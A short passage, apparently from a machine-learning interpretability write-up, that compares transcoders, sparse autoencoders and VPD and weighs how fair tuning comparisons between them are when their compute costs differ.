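Other rankings are more stable. In the study by Korznikov and colleagues, transcoders beat autoencoders at every setting tested. Both examples compare dictionaries with one another, so they can't show how much the ranking of VPD and transcoders would change.

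Testing that directly would require deciding what counts as equal tuning. VPD would use far more computation if each method got ten runs. With equal computation, a researcher could train about 150 large transcoder sets for every VPD run on the Pile model, and would have many more chances to find good settings for the transcoders.
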